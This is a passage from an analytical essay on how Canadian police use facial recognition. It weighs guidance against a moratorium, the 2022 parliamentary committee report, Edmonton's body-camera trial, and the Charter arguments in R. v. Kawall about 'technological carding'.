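| New programmes | Approval by, or notice to, an oversight body | Explicit legal approval for federal bodies |
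| Regulator's powers | Audits and binding orders | Limits and moratoriums after a public process |

The two plans would produce fairly similar rules for searches of a mugshot database. They differ most on live facial recognition and on what police should do until Parliament acts. The commissioners called their guidance a helpful interim measure. That is reasonable if the interim is short, but the longer it lasts, the more police depend on rules that nobody can enforce.

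A moratorium would also give police a reason to want legislation. They have little to gain from a new law while they can use facial recognition under old ones. Under a moratorium, they would have to persuade Parliament to pass a statute, and the public would hear their arguments before the programmes began.

But a moratorium without exceptions would stop police from using facial recognition to find missing people or identify abused children. Israel's opening statement included no exception for these searches, whereas the commissioners' framework could allow them under strict conditions. This seems to me an advantage of regulated use, at least where police can show that the searches work. A moratorium with a narrow exception for victims would keep most of what Israel wanted.

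A moratorium, like guidance or a statute, would need audits and penalties to enforce it. EPIC noted that police managers can hardly detect the free trials that companies offer to individual officers, and used this to argue against guidance. But the RCMP's trial accounts could have gone just as unnoticed under a moratorium.

Limiting searches to serious crimes would also solve only part of the problem. It would prevent arrests like the one for shoplifting in Detroit, but the remaining searches would be no more accurate, and a false match in a murder case can do far more harm than one in a theft case.

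### Parliament's response

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics accepted much of the critics' case. In October 2022 it published *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 19 recommendations. Law360 Canada reported that the committee found existing law did not adequately regulate the technology and called for a national pause on its use, particularly by police. Members of all four parties on the committee supported the recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian lawmakers recommend moratorium regulations for facial recognition use*.

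The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *ETHI report on facial recognition technology released* highlights recommendation 17, which would change both federal privacy laws to forbid capturing Canadians' images from the internet or public spaces to fill facial recognition databases. That change would outlaw Clearview's method without any need to argue over what "publicly available" means. It might not stop police from photographing someone in the street and searching for the face in an existing mugshot database.

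A committee can only recommend, so its call for a pause did not bind any police force. The main bill before Parliament at the time was Bill C-27, which the government had introduced on the day Israel testified. It would have replaced the privacy rules for companies and created a law on artificial intelligence, but it died in January 2025 when prorogation ended the session. Even if it had passed, it would not have reformed the Privacy Act, which governs the RCMP.

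Parliament does not appear to have passed a statute on police facial recognition since then, but provincial regulators have continued to write guidance. Ontario's commissioner wrote guidance on mugshot databases, which Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs* quotes as acknowledging that the lawfulness of these programmes was still unsettled.

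### The Edmonton trial

In December 2025, Edmonton police began a trial of body cameras that use facial recognition to compare the faces they record with those on a watch list. The police started before Alberta's privacy commissioner had reviewed their privacy impact assessment, which led to a dispute over whether they should have waited.

The 2022 guidance does not resolve that dispute. The commissioners told police to complete an assessment before any programme, including a pilot, and to consult the regulator early, but did not tell them to wait for its approval. The statute the commissioners proposed might not have stopped the trial either, if Parliament or a province had chosen to require advance notice instead of prior approval. Only a requirement for prior approval would clearly have made the police wait.

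A watch list makes the trial easier to defend than a Clearview search, because police choose whom they are looking for and don't need to search billions of strangers' photographs. But to find someone on the list, the software must also analyse the faces of people who are not on it. Whether this counts as targeted use or mass surveillance under the commissioners' framework depends partly on how many passers-by the cameras scan and whether police keep any of their data.

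The commissioners' final guidance distinguishes live recognition from "quasi-live" recognition, in which the software processes images automatically but after a significant delay. A ban that covered only live recognition would still let police run body camera footage through the software at the end of a shift. Officers could not then stop someone in the street because of a false match, but the software would still check everyone the camera recorded.

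Israel does not appear to have commented publicly on the trial. His proposed ban would cover body cameras that identify people live in public, but its wording leaves unclear whether it would cover cameras that identify them later. His proposals for the Privacy Act and federal bodies would not apply to Edmonton's police, because provincial privacy law governs municipal forces. To stop a similar trial in another city, Parliament would have to use the Criminal Code, or each province would have to change its own law.

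## Does the Charter protect people whose photographs police run through facial recognition?

Without a statute on facial recognition, the limits on a police search depend largely on the Charter, which judges apply only when someone challenges what police did. Keenan Kawall did so in an Ontario aggravated assault case. The Court of Appeal for Ontario summarised the trial in *R. v. Kawall* (2026), a short ruling that let the CCLA intervene in his appeal. Israel's post about the case for the CCLA adds some detail.

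### From a parking lot to a search warrant

An officer photographed Kawall in a parking lot. Israel says the two were face to face and police had no basis for taking the picture except to compile identifying information about him. About three weeks later, a low-quality video recorded an offence involving two suspects. Police identified one as a Mr. Siddiqui and connected the other to the parking-lot photograph because he had "the same height and same hair" and had interacted with Siddiqui.

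Police then ran the parking-lot photograph through facial recognition, which returned 193 candidates. Someone compared photographs by hand, picked Kawall as the match and sent his name to the officer investigating the assault. After further investigation, police got a warrant to search his address for clothes like those the suspect had worn.

The facial recognition search could only identify the man in the parking lot. Police themselves had judged from his height, hair and companions that he might be the attacker, and even a perfect match would not have strengthened that connection. The candidate list was also nearly eight times as long as the one in Israel's example to Parliament. The appeal court's ruling does not give Kawall's rank on the list or the reviewer's reasons for choosing him.

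### Section 8 and the carding regulation

Section 8 protects personal, territorial and informational privacy, as the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 8* explains, but it forbids only unreasonable searches. A court first asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, because without one there was no search in the constitutional sense. If there was a search, the court asks whether the law authorised it, whether that law is reasonable, and whether police carried out the search reasonably.

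AHBL's *Important decision on the use of video surveillance in policing*, a law firm's note on a Vancouver case, divides the first step into four questions: what the subject matter of the alleged search was, whether the person had a direct interest in it, whether they expected privacy in it, and whether that expectation was objectively reasonable.

Kawall's lawyers challenged the taking of the photograph, arguing that the officer had breached section 8 by breaching Ontario's carding regulation. They asked the judge to strike the photograph and the facial recognition results from the document police had used to get the warrant. When a judge does this, the warrant survives only if the remaining material could have justified it.

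The regulation, O. Reg. 58/16, prohibited police from collecting identifying information from people without their informed consent, subject to some exceptions. Israel describes it as a ban on collecting such information without verifiable grounds to suspect criminal activity. Ontario revoked it in 2024. Its replacement, the Government of Ontario's *Collection of Identifying Information in Certain Circumstances* (2023), has the same name and has applied since 1 April 2024. The appeal concerns the old regulation, so the court's interpretation of it will apply to the new one only where the wording is similar. A ruling on section 8 of the Charter would matter under either version.

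The trial judge agreed that the officer had contravened the regulation but found no breach of section 8, largely because the officer took the photograph in a public place. The judge also noted that several video cameras were recording Kawall there anyway, and that the officer did not take the photograph intending to use facial recognition. The judge concluded that Kawall had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the photograph in those circumstances.

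The two findings are compatible, because an officer can break a rule about collecting information without intruding on anything the Charter protects. But if Kawall had passed the first step, the breach would have mattered a great deal. Police would have needed legal authority for the search, and it is hard to see what authority they could have had for a photograph that a regulation forbade.

The judge's point about the other cameras can be challenged. In *R. v. Jarvis*, a 2019 case about a teacher who secretly filmed students, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the idea that people lose their privacy wherever someone might observe or record them, as the CCLA's *Privacy wins Jarvis decision confirms privacy rights exist in public spaces* explains. But *Jarvis* was a voyeurism prosecution, and the teacher's filming was covert and sexual. An officer who openly photographs someone's face intrudes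 less, unless what police can later do with the picture counts as part of the intrusion.

### "Technological carding"

Israel argues that it does. In his post, which the CCLA (2026) published on 20 March, he writes that police did not ask Kawall for his name because a photograph is now enough to identify someone. He says taking one without grounds therefore has the same effect as demanding identification, and calls this "technological carding".

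Israel uses this to argue that a person photographed in a face-to-face encounter is providing identifying information, so the regulation applies. He treats this as a question for the appeal court, even though the trial judge had already found a breach. He also uses it to argue that courts cannot ignore police search capabilities when they decide how much privacy people can expect in public.

Israel's post is separate from the CCLA's legal argument. Lawyers from Norton Rose Fulbright represented the organisation, and their factum, the written argument for the court, does not appear to be online. Israel reports that the CCLA argued the claim about the regulation, but he presents much of the rest as the organisation's view. He also warns of discriminatory bias, which the court had barred the lawyers from arguing, so we cannot assume that the judges heard everything in the post.

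Israel mentions a recommendation to amend the regulation to exclude "general video surveillance or the incidental photographing or recording of an individual", and replies that this photograph was deliberate. The recommendation may support him more than this reply does, because an exemption for incidental photographs would be unnecessary if the regulation did not cover photographs at all. However, drafters sometimes add exemptions just to remove doubt.

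The claim that a photograph is enough needs more qualifying. Police in Toronto, York Region, Peel Region, Calgary and Edmonton run facial recognition on mugshot databases, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice Paper 2 Law Enforcement Use* (2025). These searches cannot identify someone who has never had a mugshot taken. Israel concedes that Ontario police cannot currently identify just anyone in Canada, so for many people a photograph still gives officers much less information than a name would.

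For people already in the database, it may give officers just as much. They are not a random group. The Law Commission of Ontario cites a human rights inquiry which found that Black people in Toronto were charged at 3.9 times the rate of white people and were overrepresented in cases where the charges were later withdrawn. "Technological carding" therefore better describes what can happen to people police have arrested before than what can happen to everyone else.

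Israel adds that people are increasingly aware that police have facial recognition. This could weaken his argument, since people who know that police can identify them may expect less anonymity. Courts can avoid the problem by asking what privacy people ought to have, and the CCLA reads *Jarvis* as confirming this "contextual, normative approach". Otherwise, police could reduce the Charter's protection by buying better software and publicizing it. Israel also cites the British Columbia ruling against Clearview on anonymity, but that case was about a company's duties under a privacy statute.

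### Does the officer's intention matter?

The trial judge found that the officer did not have facial recognition in mind, while Israel stresses that police knew they could use it to identify the person in the photograph at any time. Both can be true, because an officer can know about a tool without planning to use it. But Israel goes too far when he says police did not ask for Kawall's name *because* they did not have to. If the officer was not thinking of facial recognition, it cannot explain why the officer did not ask.

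The rest of his argument does not depend on that explanation. Under the regulation, it matters whether police were collecting identifying information, and Israel says they explicitly intended to compile a file on Kawall. Officers can use a photograph to identify someone without software, for instance by showing it to colleagues or witnesses.

Section 8 is less straightforward. Courts define the subject matter of a search by asking "what the police were really after", as AHBL notes. Although this sounds like a question about motive, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada in *R. v. Bykovets*, a 2024 case about internet addresses, looked at what the information could reveal and declined to judge privacy by the one use police said they had in mind. Passers-by can see a face but not an internet address, so *Bykovets* does not decide Kawall's case, but it does make the officer's lack of intention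 a weaker answer to Kawall's argument.

Kawall's side could also avoid the issue by treating the facial recognition search as a separate search under section 8, since police ran it three weeks later to get a name, whatever the officer's purpose in the parking lot. This approach could also cover a still from a CCTV camera, which "technological carding" leaves out because no officer meets the person. The disadvantage for Kawall is that the search is easier to justify than the original photograph, because by then police were investigating a serious assault and had some reason, however weak, to identify the man in the picture.

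### What the court let the CCLA argue

Associate Chief Justice Fairburn heard the CCLA's request to intervene on 27 February 2026. The Crown did not oppose the request but asked her to confine the CCLA to the matters properly before the court. She agreed that the CCLA could not "transform this appeal into something it is not", and set several limits.

Neither side had challenged the constitutionality of facial recognition. The trial had focused on the taking of the photograph, so the record could not support firm findings about the technology. Fairburn held that academic studies might be relevant, but that the CCLA could not use them as evidence because nobody had tested them in court.

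She also excluded the argument that facial recognition makes bias and discrimination in policing worse. There was no evidence of this in the case, and Kawall had declined to pursue racial bias when the trial judge raised it. The argument would also have added a new issue less than three weeks before the hearing.

These limits exclude much of what Israel told Parliament, including the test results on racial bias. They barely weaken the carding argument, which depends on what police can do with a photograph and would be stronger if the software made no mistakes. Fairburn accepted that the CCLA could address how the availability of facial recognition affects the section 8 analysis.

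Over the Crown's objection, she also let the CCLA make submissions on whether using facial recognition breaches section 8, but only where the photograph was unlawfully obtained. Even if Kawall wins on that ground, police may still not know whether they need a warrant to search with a lawfully obtained picture, such as a shop's CCTV still.

The people in the database have a separate claim to privacy, which is not at issue in the appeal. The Law Commission of Ontario notes that courts have repeatedly held that section 8 protects fingerprints and mugshots police collect from people who are not convicted. But the Identification of Criminals Act arguably authorizes police to search those mugshots.

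### Waiting for a judgment

The court scheduled the appeal for 17 March 2026, and Israel confirmed in a post that the CCLA appeared. The court does not seem to have published a judgment since. For now the trial ruling stands, though a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

The Law Commission of Ontario warns that "regulation by courts" will lag several years behind the technology, and that rulings often depend on narrow facts. Kawall's case has both problems. The trial decisions that Israel cites date from 2022, and Ontario had replaced the regulation before the appeal court heard the case. Police mostly write their own rules. Fritsch (2025) reports in *Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that only the York and Peel regional forces have adopted a policy specifically for operating facial recognition systems.

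Defendants also need to know about a search before they can challenge it. Kawall could object because police had put the results in their warrant application. An investigation cited by the Law Commission of Ontario reported that police in 15 US states used facial recognition in more than 1,000 cases and routinely failed to tell defendants.

Canadian courts have sometimes required more openness on other grounds. In *Ali v. Canada*, a Somali refugee lost their status because of a mistaken photo comparison. The Federal Court held that fairness required more than an assurance that officials had not used facial recognition, because refugees must be able to challenge the source and method of the evidence against them. Such disclosure helps people contest a wrong match, but it would not address Kawall's complaint that the officer should never have taken the photograph, even if police matched it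 to the right man.
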